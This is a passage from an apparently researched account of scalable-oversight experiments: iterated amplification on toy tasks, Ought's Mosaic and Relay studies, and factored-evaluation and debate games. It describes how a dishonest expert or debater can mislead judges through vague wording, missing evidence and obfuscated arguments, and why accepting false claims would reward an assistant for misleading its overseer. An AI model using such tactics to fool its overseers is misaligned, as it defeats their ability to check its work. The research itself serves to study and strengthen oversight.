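A training step splits a question only one level down, which takes two questions to X and at most one lookup, whether the original question covers 13 moves or 63. Splitting a 13-move question all the way down would produce two six-move questions, then four three-move questions, and finally 13 lookups, which is no better than following the table 13 times.

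X's training must also include enough two- and three-move questions, because all the others depend on them. The researchers therefore divided the values of *k* into five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) and gave each range an equal share of the questions. If they had picked *k* uniformly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have involved at least 32 moves, and only about 3% would have involved two or three. Halving a number in one range and rounding down always gives a number in the range below. For example, 13 becomes 6 and then 3.

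### How errors pass from level to level

Suppose X answers 95% of six-move questions correctly. H′ needs two of these answers for a 13-move question, so if the errors are independent, it is right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). A mistake in the first answer spoils the result because H′ then asks its second question about the wrong item.

If X learned to match that 90% and got no better, accuracy would fall to about 81% at 26 moves and 66% at 52 moves. To answer 90% of 52-move questions correctly, X would need to get about 98.7% of the six-move questions right.

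H′ could answer two- and three-move questions without X, so its accuracy on them quickly approached 100%. X learned those answers, and H′ could then rely on them for questions of four to seven moves, and so on up to 63. At every level, X was a little less accurate than the group it was copying, which was a little less accurate than X had been at the level below. Accuracy also dropped each time the tables got bigger.

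Training continued at every level, so the early mistakes did not become permanent. When X improved at six-move questions, H′ started producing better answers to 13-move questions, and these replaced the old ones in X's training data. The lookups at the bottom were always right, so corrections could spread upwards from there. A real task may have no level where the answers are always right, and a mistake in the smallest answers would then spread upwards too.

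### Improving a guess

The shortest-path task came closest to the kind of judgment that approval requires. To find the distance between two points that have no direct link, H must choose a first step. It gets one suggestion from X and a second either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both are real neighbours, H asks X how far each one is from the destination and chooses the closer.

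Suppose X suggests going through point A, and the random choice is point B. X estimates that the destination is five steps from A and three from B, so H answers B. X trains on that answer and becomes more likely to suggest B itself.

At first, X's estimates of distance are as poor as its suggestions. But H can check whether two points have a direct link, so X soon gets reliable answers about distances of one step. These help H compare routes of two steps, then three, and eventually X can find long routes that nobody has shown it.

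H acts here as an overseer that compares two proposals with X's help. However, X only imitates the winning proposal and never receives a rating for its own. The search is also very easy. With 128 links among 64 points, each point has two outgoing links on average, so a random choice will often be the best one. Random suggestions would be far less useful to someone designing a transit system, because most possible changes to a plan make it worse.

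### Results

Christiano and colleagues compared a network trained by iterated amplification with one trained on the correct answers. The first network learned to solve all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. OpenAI stressed that the aim was to match ordinary supervised training with less information, not to beat it.

Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task. If H were a person who spent a minute on each call, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours. At the same speed, writing out ten million answers would take more than 160,000 hours, even if the person knew how to find them.

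Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. To produce one answer for X to learn from, the system ran X and H′ between three and ten times each. X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. The researchers produced the answers on a separate machine while X was training, which kept the total time the same.

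They expected a realistic task to need many more calls to H, since H′ might have to be a high-quality language model to predict what a person would ask, but still to be less demanding than learning the whole task from correct answers. The count of calls leaves out the primitive questions, which the system answered automatically throughout training. This omission makes little difference when the facts are in a table of numbers, but in a hundred-page construction plan, a person or a model has to find each fact and may misread it.

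### What the design could not test

The paper states that its experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways in which they would do it. Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Wentworth raised doubts about exactly these questions. OpenAI left people out because they would complicate a first experiment, and planned to include them later.

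The researchers also knew that a network like X could learn the tasks, because the comparison network had mastered them from correct answers. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that distillation can't always work, because the full tree of subquestions may grow exponentially and a model generally can't do all that work in one step.

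Evans and colleagues use multiplication as an example. A model can learn to split 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and by repeating such splits it could multiply numbers of any size. But a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from millions of correct answers, and learning from its own answers would generally be harder still. Imperfect distillation can be good enough, though. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, compresses an enormous tree of possible games into one network and plays very well, though not perfectly. Evans and colleagues suggest that a model could answer easy questions in one step and split a question when it is unsure.

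They also note that the 2018 experiments trained a new model for each task, and that each task splits into smaller versions of itself. For example, a question about a path leads only to more questions about paths. Most problems, such as the comparison of transit designs, are more varied.

Evans and colleagues proposed school mathematics as the next step. An example question is to find the slope of *f*(*x*) = *x* × *g*(*x*) + 3*x*³ at *x* = 1, where *g*(*y*) = *y* − 2. One copy of the model simplifies *f* to 3*x*³ + *x*² − 2*x*, another differentiates that to get 9*x*² + 2*x* − 2, and a third substitutes *x* = 1 and gets 9. Since these are all copies of one model, it has to learn all three skills and how to decide which one it needs.

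An existing set of such problems offered a way to measure progress. The best ordinary network got 76% of the answers right on problems like those it had trained on, but only 50% when the numbers were larger or the problems longer. Evans and colleagues hoped that splitting the harder problems would raise the 50% figure. They weren't working on the project, and in July 2019 they knew of no published implementation of the method besides the original one.

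The 2018 experiments also barely tested the safety argument. X imitated the group's answers, so the experiments did not test approval as a reward. X had little opportunity to mislead H, because its answers were things like "item 7" or "four steps", which could be wrong but not persuasive. H was a fixed program that always asked sensible questions and could not be flattered or confused. The results therefore support the claim that a group can teach a model to do more than it could before, but they provide no evidence about whether the overseer stays in control when the model can choose its words.

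The finished model also answers without splitting the question, so its method can differ from H's. In the eight-entry table above, item 1 goes to 4, 7, 2, 8 and back to 1, a loop of five moves. X might learn to notice this, work out that 13 moves are two full loops plus three moves, and answer 2 without considering six moves. That would be a better method than H's, but X might also learn a shortcut that works only for short loops. Its answers would look just as good until it was given a table with a long loop, and an overseer who had checked all of H's subquestions would have no warning of this.

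### A reimplementation with a faulty overseer

In the original experiments, the overseer H never made mistakes. Richard Möhn, a software developer in Japan, wanted to know what would happen if H sometimes did. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan, which he pursued with funding from Christiano. He would change the 2018 system so that the learner X learned from rewards instead of imitation, then add failures to see whether they grew or shrank during training. If they shrank, developers might not need extra safeguards such as having several copies vote on each decision.

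Christiano had released the code, and William Saunders modified it. Möhn made further changes and published the result in *Usable implementation of IDA available* so that other researchers could run it easily.

Möhn began with the version that learns by imitation, using a very small model on easy tasks. He found that the model became more reliable than the overseer it was copying. He called this encouraging, but thought the tests had otherwise taught him little, and his own mistakes had made some of the results useless.

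A model trained to imitate an overseer can be more reliable than the overseer. Suppose the overseer gives the right answer to a question 90% of the time and a random wrong answer the other 10%. A model that learns to predict these answers will assign the right one by far the highest probability, so if it always gives the most likely answer, it will be right every time. Imitation can therefore remove random errors, but not a mistake the overseer makes whenever the same question comes up, because that mistake is then the most likely answer.

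The version with rewards was the more important half of the project, since it would have tested whether approval still works when the overseer is unreliable. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn wrote that Christiano had funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two other funds had then turned him down. He left the field that March before getting to the version with rewards, and reported no results from it.

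## Experiments with people who divided the work of answering

Researchers already knew how to split the five tasks in the 2018 machine-learning experiments, so the results did not show whether people can split ordinary reasoning. Ought began testing this in the autumn of 2018 with experiments in which people did all the work, including the parts that amplification would eventually give to an AI system.

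### People in place of assistants

In Ought's June 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, Stuhlmüller said Ought used people because machine learning was not yet good enough to answer complex questions in ordinary language. A volunteer who sees one subquestion and writes a short answer is in the same position as one copy of the assistant, X. If a group of volunteers can solve a problem this way, models of similar ability might too. Ought planned to automate the volunteers' work gradually as models improved.

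Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford University, had founded Ought to make machine learning useful for questions with no clear measure of success. Someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery, for example, may wait years to learn the outcome and still not know whether it was the right choice. Ought (2018) looked for methods that would become more helpful as models and computers improved, without needing more data from people.

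Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* describes a $525,000 grant to Ought, then a new organisation, in May 2018. One of the reasons for the grant was that Christiano, who advised the foundation, was excited by Ought's plan. Christiano, whose theory Ought was testing, also gave it money himself.

By the end of the year, Ought had run about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half with a web app called Mosaic and half with another called Relay.

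### Reading questions in 90 seconds

Mosaic follows the tree-shaped design from Stuhlmüller's 2018 talks, with a time budget for each question. A participant sees one workspace, which contains a single question or subquestion and a limited amount of text.

Ought first expected a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so the developers wrote a scheduler instead. It keeps two people from working on the same workspace at once, spreads effort evenly over the main questions, and makes sure subquestions have answers before anyone returns to the question above them.

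Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including time spent discussing strategy. All but one session used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. All but the last session had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

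Suppose a question asks why the writer of a passage about whaling mentions the price of lamp oil, and offers four reasons to choose from. Someone who has just read the passage might choose one in half a minute. In Mosaic, the first participant might ask where the passage mentions the price and what the writer is arguing at that point, then ask which of the four reasons fits the answers. The people who look up the passage don't know the four reasons. If one of them replies only that the writer is discussing trade, somebody has to ask again.

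### The cost of dividing a question

Questions that took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours when its members divided the work, roughly twelve times as long. If Ought meant elapsed time, with several people working at once, total labour increased even more. The sessions lasted an hour, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

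A twelvefold slowdown is a weak objection to iterated amplification, because distillation is supposed to remove the extra work from the finished model, but it severely limits experiments with people. Fifty hours allow at most 2,000 turns of 90 seconds, while the six-level HCH tree described earlier needs more than 1.1 million copies for one answer.

Reusing earlier work could make larger trees practical. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a separate program, Affable, that records what a person does in a workspace and repeats it whenever the same situation comes up. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After a person had worked through two small expressions, Affable could evaluate every later one without help. Mosaic had no such automation, and it would have helped less there because questions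 about a reading passage seldom match word for word.

### Limiting text instead of time

Ought came to think that the 90-second limit made the problem unnecessarily hard. The limit forced participants to divide the work, but it also made them frantic. Ought was more optimistic about limiting how much text each workspace could receive and send, for example to 400 characters (about 70 words) each way.

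A limit on text is closer to the idea behind the factored cognition hypothesis than a time limit is. A slow reader may fail at a small, clear piece of work because time runs out, which does not show whether the piece was too small. With a limit on text, the same person can think carefully and still know very little about the rest of the problem. But Ought drew this lesson from watching the sessions and listening to participants, and did not report a test of both limits on the same questions.

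For a limit on text to force people to divide the work, the problem must also be long. Many hard mathematical problems, unlike an SAT passage, fit into 400 characters. The first person to receive one could spend an hour on it and solve it alone without breaking any rule.

### Oracles and norms

To make the trees smaller, Ought added participants it called oracles. An oracle has all the background information and no time limit, and it directly answers subquestions that people could clearly solve by splitting them further. The other participants work on the parts where splitting might fail.

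If each question has three subquestions and the splitting goes six levels down, the tree contains 1,093 questions, which would take more than 27 hours to answer at 90 seconds each. If oracles answer two of every three subquestions, they answer twelve questions and leave only seven for the ordinary participants, who need about ten and a half minutes.

The saving depends on choosing the right branches. If an oracle answers the one subquestion that nobody could have split, the group will reach a good answer and the experimenters will wrongly credit decomposition. An oracle who knows the main question might also include something that an isolated helper wouldn't have known to mention.

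Groups also needed shared norms. For instance, a participant with ten minutes to work on a branch may see after one minute that it leads nowhere, and must then decide whether to keep trying or return the other nine minutes for someone else to use. Participants collected suggestions in a strategy document, but by December they had no set of norms that everyone accepted and followed.

Ought therefore wanted a fairly permanent group that could get better at splitting questions. At first it had asked people to observe certain limits, such as not opening too many linked texts, but it later let them do anything Mosaic allowed.

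Mosaic used a permanent group, and in one session the participants worked on five SAT questions, so each of them may well have seen and remembered several pieces of the same question. Copies of an assistant would not remember earlier pieces. The isolation in Mosaic was therefore probably weaker than the theory requires, and the slowdown might have been worse with a new person for every piece.

The trouble with norms is also relevant to Shah's later point about reusing one method of collaboration everywhere. After seven sessions, the Mosaic participants had only started looking for such a method.

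### Programming in relay

The second app, Relay, did not use the tree. A participant worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left it to the next person, who continued from the notes and code. Ben Goldhaber built Relay to find out how people would divide a problem if nobody told them how. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs and that checks answers automatically. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first participant might notice that the sums fall into two groups, those that use the largest allowed number and those that don't. They might also notice that a program can count each group by solving a smaller version of the same problem. The next participant could write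 that program, and a third could test it on the number 5, which has six such sums, before running it on 100.

Relay tested whether people can make progress in short turns, which was also Yudkowsky's question about copies that live for one day. But Relay players already knew how to program and didn't have to build up a new field from nothing. Everyone in a relay could also see the whole problem and all the earlier work, so it did not test whether people can contribute without knowing the larger task.

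In December 2018, Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours. Twenty-five of the problems had at least five attempts. The participants solved four.

Goldhaber and Owain Evans published a fuller account in July 2020, with 103 volunteers and 48 hours. The new totals probably include a few late sign-ups and turns that the first count missed. The December figures are consistent with one another, since 281 turns of ten minutes come to just under 47 hours. Both accounts have 40 problems and four solutions.

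### Four solutions out of forty

The success rate of one in ten doesn't clearly show that the relay failed, because most of the problems received very little work. They averaged seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 had fewer than five turns. Goldhaber and Evans thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and they expected a relay to be substantially slower. If it were five times slower, an easy problem would need ten turns and a hard one 45.

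Relay was also too small to test Shah's prediction that ten-minute turns would make the work more than 50 times slower. At that rate, a problem that takes one person an hour would take more than 50 hours, which is longer than all the relays combined.

The individual chains are more informative. In a problem called Prize Strings, players had to work out how many different attendance records would win a pupil a prize, and they solved it in three turns by building on one another's work. This is weak evidence against Wentworth's expectation that when a group succeeds, one member will usually have solved the whole problem. Seven people made good progress on another problem without finishing it. On a third, the answer after 13 attempts was off by only 0.00000001, which the website still counts as wrong.

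The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by exactly one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The problem is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that are both. The players' program recorded which digits had appeared, but one line failed to mark the first digit. The mistake stayed in the code until the last player, and Goldhaber and Evans thought it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

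A small test could have exposed this mistake. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and its only 9 is the first digit. A program that doesn't mark the first digit would treat the 9 as missing and report that there are no such numbers. A player with ten minutes might have had time for this test, but probably not to check all the code.

Such a bug is more likely in a longer chain. If each turn has a 5% chance of adding one that nobody notices, a chain of seven turns has about a 70% chance of having none, and a chain of 41 has about a 12% chance. The people in a relay were mostly strangers, so they had little reason to trust the code they received, and they had too little time to go through it.

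### Notes for the next person

Reading also took up much of a turn. One participant described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. The same participant made the most progress when a previous player had left a small task that could be understood on its own. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, someone had written that the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Programming the test took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem.

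Players developed habits for this without being told to. They marked their notes with square brackets and crossed out dead ends so later players could see what to skip. In one relay, several players used their turns only to tidy the document and write down what to do next. Ought thought it helped to plan for the next participant's turn, write tests for parts of the solution and keep a list of tasks. It did not claim to know which of these habits mattered most.

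Many people took several turns to learn to play this way. Good programmers instinctively try to get as far as possible in ten minutes, but a relay often benefits more from a smaller contribution that leaves the work in order. Because there were so many newcomers, people who were still learning this probably took a large share of the 281 turns.

### Other explanations for failure

Some of the Relay players could not have solved the problems alone, even with unlimited time. Skill at Project Euler varies greatly, and a chain can stall when the next few people don't know the mathematics. Copies of one assistant would avoid this because they would all have the same skill, but they would also share any gap in their knowledge.

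Ought did not have a group of people solve the same problems alone, so it is hard to separate the effect of dividing the work from the difficulty of the problems. Goldhaber and Evans had made no rigorous comparison, so they concluded only that inexperienced players were "probably" less efficient in relay. Goldhaber later said that he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

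A better experiment would start by measuring which problems each player can solve alone and how long they take. One group could then work in relay, while other players each worked alone on one problem in ten-minute turns, days apart, with only their notes to help them. If the solo players did well and the relay group did badly, the difficulty would be in passing work between people. If both did badly, the turns would be too short.

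Earlier in 2018, Ought had planned a similar comparison for Mosaic, with about five participants. It wanted to measure how much harder a question becomes when a different person handles each piece than when one person does the entire breakdown. The December report did not include this comparison. After the first relays, Ought started using regular teams, which could reduce the problems with newcomers and with strangers' code but would not provide a comparison with one person working alone.

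### Neither easy nor hard

Ought called all these experiments exploratory and said they were meant to improve its methods. Ought's author concluded only that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The author was confident that the Mosaic participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

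That caution was justified, because the sessions can't show whether quality falls, as Wei Dai predicted, when the pieces become too small for people to draw on their experience. The SAT participants relied on years of experience with English whenever they read a sentence, and Ought did not give the same question to groups with larger and smaller pieces. Ought wanted to move towards much finer splitting, in which people would follow something more like an algorithm for working with concepts.

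Splitting the work more finely would make the trees bigger, and they were already too big to finish in an hour. In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing the work of answering to dividing the work of judging answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change, including that any interesting task had turned out to need "extremely large trees of work".

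## Experiments with people who divided the work of judging

From March 2019, Ought's participants judged whether an answer that somebody had already written was good. Ought called this factored evaluation, and called its earlier work factored generation. If the task is to find the nouns in a sentence, participants in factored generation list the nouns, while participants in factored evaluation compare two proposed lists and choose the better one.

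### Why Ought switched

The size of the trees was one of four reasons. The oracles had made the trees smaller, but someone still had to choose which branches to leave to the ordinary participants. If an adversary chooses them and wins by finding a branch where decomposition fails, the experiment already resembles a contest over whether a proposed answer is right.

Ought also saw little point in combining many small pieces of work to reproduce what an expert could already do. If a doctor, or a neural network trained directly on the task, can give a good answer, people only need a way to recognise it. This is often easier than producing the answer, as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it.

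The remaining reason was about training. Suppose a group divides up a question about maintenance costs and writes a careful answer that the assistant can't match exactly. The assistant can aim for that answer, but to tell which of two failed attempts is better, the developer needs a separate measure of how far each one is from it. A group that judges answers can score whatever the assistant produces.

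These experiments returned to the idea of training a model on approval. In Ought's June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller asked the audience to imagine that a language model had produced the two competing answers and that the judge's choice was its reward. He said this would be effectively the same as amplification with reinforcement learning as the distillation step. Many judges produce the rating together, and each sees only a fragment. The experiments tested only whether the ratings would be good enough to learn from, and no model learned from them.

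### An honest expert and a malicious one

The first experiment was a game about short texts, such as album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. The main question might be what the reviewer thinks of the album. Two experts read the whole review, and each gives the judge an answer. One is honest, and the other tries to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge doesn't know which is which and can read at most 650 characters, about 110 words, which is too few to read the whole review.

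The judge can ask the experts up to six questions before deciding. Each question starts a new round, in which both experts answer and a different judge has to pick the honest answer by the same method. The rounds end when a judge chooses without asking anything. The experts can argue however they like, but they can't lie about what the text says or where a quotation comes from.

Stuhlmüller's example was Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge has never heard of it and must choose between two answers about whether it could have worked. She asks for the best argument that the first answer is better than the second, then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only the question about the argument's strength and two answers to it, and might ask whether the article mentions a successful test. Eventually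 some judge gets a question that a single quotation can settle.

To win, the malicious expert therefore has to either get a false answer past at least one judge who is deciding a small question, or persuade a judge to draw the wrong conclusion from true answers. The researchers hoped both would be hard.

*Progress Update October 2019* (2019) reports that more than 60 people were working on the experiments, for a total of over 150 hours a week. Each week's total was about three times the hours of all seven Mosaic sessions combined.

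### The tree that did not finish

Judging also needed large trees. Ought described an extreme case that ran for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the main question. It contained 42 subquestions, and 22 people had completed 195 assignments. That is four or five assignments per question, presumably because two experts had to answer each one and a judge might have to return to it.

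The rules allowed much larger trees. If every judge asked all six questions, three layers would contain 258 subquestions, which would take about a year at the same pace. An unfinished tree provides no evidence about the method, because nobody learns whether the judge at the top would have picked the honest answer.

Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore one path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A path six levels deep has six subquestions, while a full tree of that depth has 55,986. But the honest expert has to know which branch contains the lie, so this version would fail on an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can locate the mistake.

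### What the players tried

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played and learned who had won. Participants did develop some tactics, but many worked only under these particular rules or only for Pitchfork reviews. Several people wrote down more general strategies:

- Erol Can Akbaba split each expert's answer into separate claims, then asked for evidence for each claim and arguments about whose evidence was better.
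- Liam Donovan asked both experts how likely each answer was to be the better one and which parts were likely to mislead, then asked for the evidence that would help the judge most.
- Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the two answers, then following it.
- Saunders and Mati Roy had the experts set out a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, so that the judges could check both.

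Ought thought all of these contained promising ideas, but that none was sufficient alone. With the procedure question, for example, the malicious expert can propose a bad procedure, so another judge has to decide which procedure is better, and that may be no easier than answering the original question.

Ought concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic needed to work on strategies full time.

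Careful participants also misread questions or clicked on the wrong answer, and such a mistake could let a malicious expert win. Ought planned to give the same piece of work to several people and let them vote. In its October 2019 report, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these texts. The report does not include a figure for how often the honest expert won.

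### The same trouble at OpenAI

The physics debates that exposed obfuscated arguments had run into similar trouble earlier. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first debates, which a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with judges who didn't know the physics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

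Their early debates had no fixed structure and did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject. The team then made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, but this made vague wording more useful to the dishonest debater, who had 250 characters for an argument and could later pretend to have meant whatever was convenient.

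The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. A debater could question several copies of the opponent, who were not allowed to confer, and show the judge any contradictions. With people, the researchers approximated this by using teams of two, and it seemed to help. Their judges concentrated on the last claim in dispute but could read the earlier rounds, whereas each of Ought's judges saw one question in isolation.

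### Claim trees

For its next experiment, Ought set the structure of the argument in advance, much as Saunders and Roy had suggested. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and others.

The text was now a Roger Ebert film review. An expert, an Ought employee, read the whole review and wrote a "root claim" about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false, and then built the best case for it, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could consist only of quotations.

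Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim was supported by several subclaims, each based on its own quotations.

Judges evaluated one step at a time and did not read the review. For a lower step, the judge read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true, from 0% to 100%. For the top step, the judge read the root claim and the subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

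At least four people judged each step, and Ought pooled their estimates by taking a percentile. The 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, is 17.5%. A step passed if the pooled estimate was above a threshold. The group accepted the root claim only if every step passed.

### One tree, step by step

One of the root claims was about a film that China had banned. The claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims:

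1. The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about the interpretation of Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This makes five steps, one for each subclaim and one from the subclaims to the root claim. Suppose, hypothetically, that four judges rate the step to the root claim at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The 25th percentile is 55%, so the step passes if the threshold is 50%. If the other four steps pass too, the group accepts the claim.

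Suppose the most doubtful judge notices a gap in the argument and answers 10% instead of 40%. The 25th percentile falls to 47.5%, the top step fails, and the group rejects the claim. If Ought had used the median, the pooled estimate would have been 70% with either answer.

The four subclaims in the real argument mention politics and excitement, but none connects the two. The reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics, reach other countries. The judges overlooked this gap, and the group accepted a false claim. The second expert could not warn them because no quotation from the review could show that a piece of evidence was missing.

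### Results

Ought built 51 trees and collected 2,722 judgments. It planned to analyse only the 49 trees that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. But its published counts add up to 51 trees at depths 0 and 1, and to 49 only at depth 2.

| Depth | Trees | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
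|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 51 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 65% |
| 2 | 49 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 69% |

At depth 2, the group accepted 11 claims, of which ten were true, a precision of 0.91. There were 24 true claims in total, so recall was only 0.42. Ought cared most about precision. If the judgments were used to train an assistant, accepting a false claim would reward the assistant for misleading its overseer, while rejecting a true one would only waste a good answer.

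Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the judgments, so these figures are probably too favourable. For each depth, it looked for the combination that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Because the search required high precision, that precision can't count as a finding. The same search produced a precision of 1.0 at depth 0, where the judges knew nothing about the review and were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when Ought made them choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims.

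The combination that worked best at depth 2, the first percentile with a threshold of 23%, was also odd. Each step had seven or eight judgments on average, so the first percentile was close to the lowest estimate. Each tree had about 32 judgments, and one very low estimate was usually enough to reject the claim.

Other combinations did worse. With the first percentile and a threshold of 29%, accuracy at depth 2 was 67%. It fell to 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. Precision in the last two cases was only 0.60. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%.

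The experiment was also small. Even if Ought had fixed its settings beforehand, ten correct acceptances out of eleven would be consistent with a true precision from about 59% to nearly 100%. With two more mistakes, depth 2 would have had no advantage over depth 1.

Ought acknowledged that its results did not show whether depths 1 and 2 differed. This comparison matters most for amplification, because only depth 2 splits the argument between people who see different parts. At depth 1, each judge sees the claim and all the quotations the tree offers, and several judges repeat the same work. The improvement over depth 0 may therefore show only that people judge a claim better when they have some evidence. Depth 2 even had a slight advantage, because judges of its top step could read up to 400 characters of subclaims (some of it standard wording), while judges at depth 1 read 200 characters of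 supporting quotations.

The pattern of weak steps is somewhat better evidence that the method can work. Ought took the 25th percentile for each step and found that nine trees for false claims had at least one step below 25%, compared with one tree for true claims. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time, although Ought again picked the cut-off afterwards. The judges could sometimes find the bad step in an argument without seeing the rest of it.

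They also disagreed a great deal about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. Everyone gave high estimates to some true claims, but no false claim got uniformly low ones. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) repeated the report's verdict that the method was "brittle in its current form", even for arguments of one to five steps.

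### False claims that passed

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims the group had accepted, though its precision and accuracy figures for the same settings imply eight. In eight of the nine trees, judges did not notice that evidence was missing, as with the banned film. Eight of the nine trees also had steps that were too complicated, which suggests the pieces were still too big.

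Some false claims passed because the pieces were too small. One root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these words might reasonably think the claim is more likely true than not. But the reviewer was mocking immature adults, at least one of whom had finished college.

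A reader of the whole review would give the claim less than a 10% chance of being true. The relevant details were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters to correct the impression, when 300 would sometimes have been enough.

Ought proposed, but did not test, letting the second expert answer with claims as well as quotations. That expert could then have written that the subclaims about the banned film never establish what the reviewer was glad about, or that the "kids" were adults. The judges would need a way to check these rebuttals, so each would need its own evidence and possibly a rebuttal in turn.

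### True claims that failed

The group rejected 12 of the 24 true claims at the same settings. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. For example, experts chose a vague root claim or a subclaim more specific than the argument needed. Better checking could prevent many of these mistakes.

In six rejections, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver blowing smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The whole paragraph makes clear that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does. A judge who saw only a few short quotations would have little reason to think the review was favourable.

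Wei Dai had predicted this kind of loss when he argued that people understand some things only by reading them in context. Ought expected larger trees to help because they would leave room to discuss such nuances. It hoped a depth-5 tree would eventually let judges settle a wider range of claims, including claims about whole collections of books.

The weakest-link rule makes that difficult. If every claim has three subclaims, a depth-2 tree has four steps and a depth-5 tree has 121. If judges independently pass each sound step 90% of the time, they would accept about 66% of true claims at depth 2 and almost none at depth 5. Even at 99%, they would accept only about 30% at depth 5. Larger trees therefore need much more reliable judgments, or a rule that allows an argument a few weak steps.

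Dividing a question into smaller steps might make judgments more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some subtasks will still be hard to judge, and experts will disagree about them. Its example is how much weight to give a single experiment when deciding whether an AI agent is scheming. Splitting the problem is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Ought's experiment didn't establish that its steps were easier, and its judges disagreed widely even about a few lines of a film review.

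### Other weaknesses of the design

The expert who wrote each claim also built the argument for it, and Ought had asked for claims that depth-2 trees could support well. These experts worked for Ought and knew the experiment's purpose. The trees were so small that the claims had to stay close to the text, so the results may not apply to conclusions that take more reasoning.

Many judges worked on several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to schedule them on different trees, asked them whether they had learned anything from another step, and discarded their judgments if they had. It also never showed the same judge both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version. These precautions depended partly on judges noticing what had influenced them. Ought also revised the judges' instructions slightly during the experiments, though it didn't think this had affected the results.

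For the next experiment, Ought wanted to fix the settings in advance, write the claims separately from the arguments, and perhaps begin with a simpler task, such as arithmetic. If deeper trees had clearly done better on such a task, that would have been the first good evidence that dividing a judgment improves it.

### What happened afterwards

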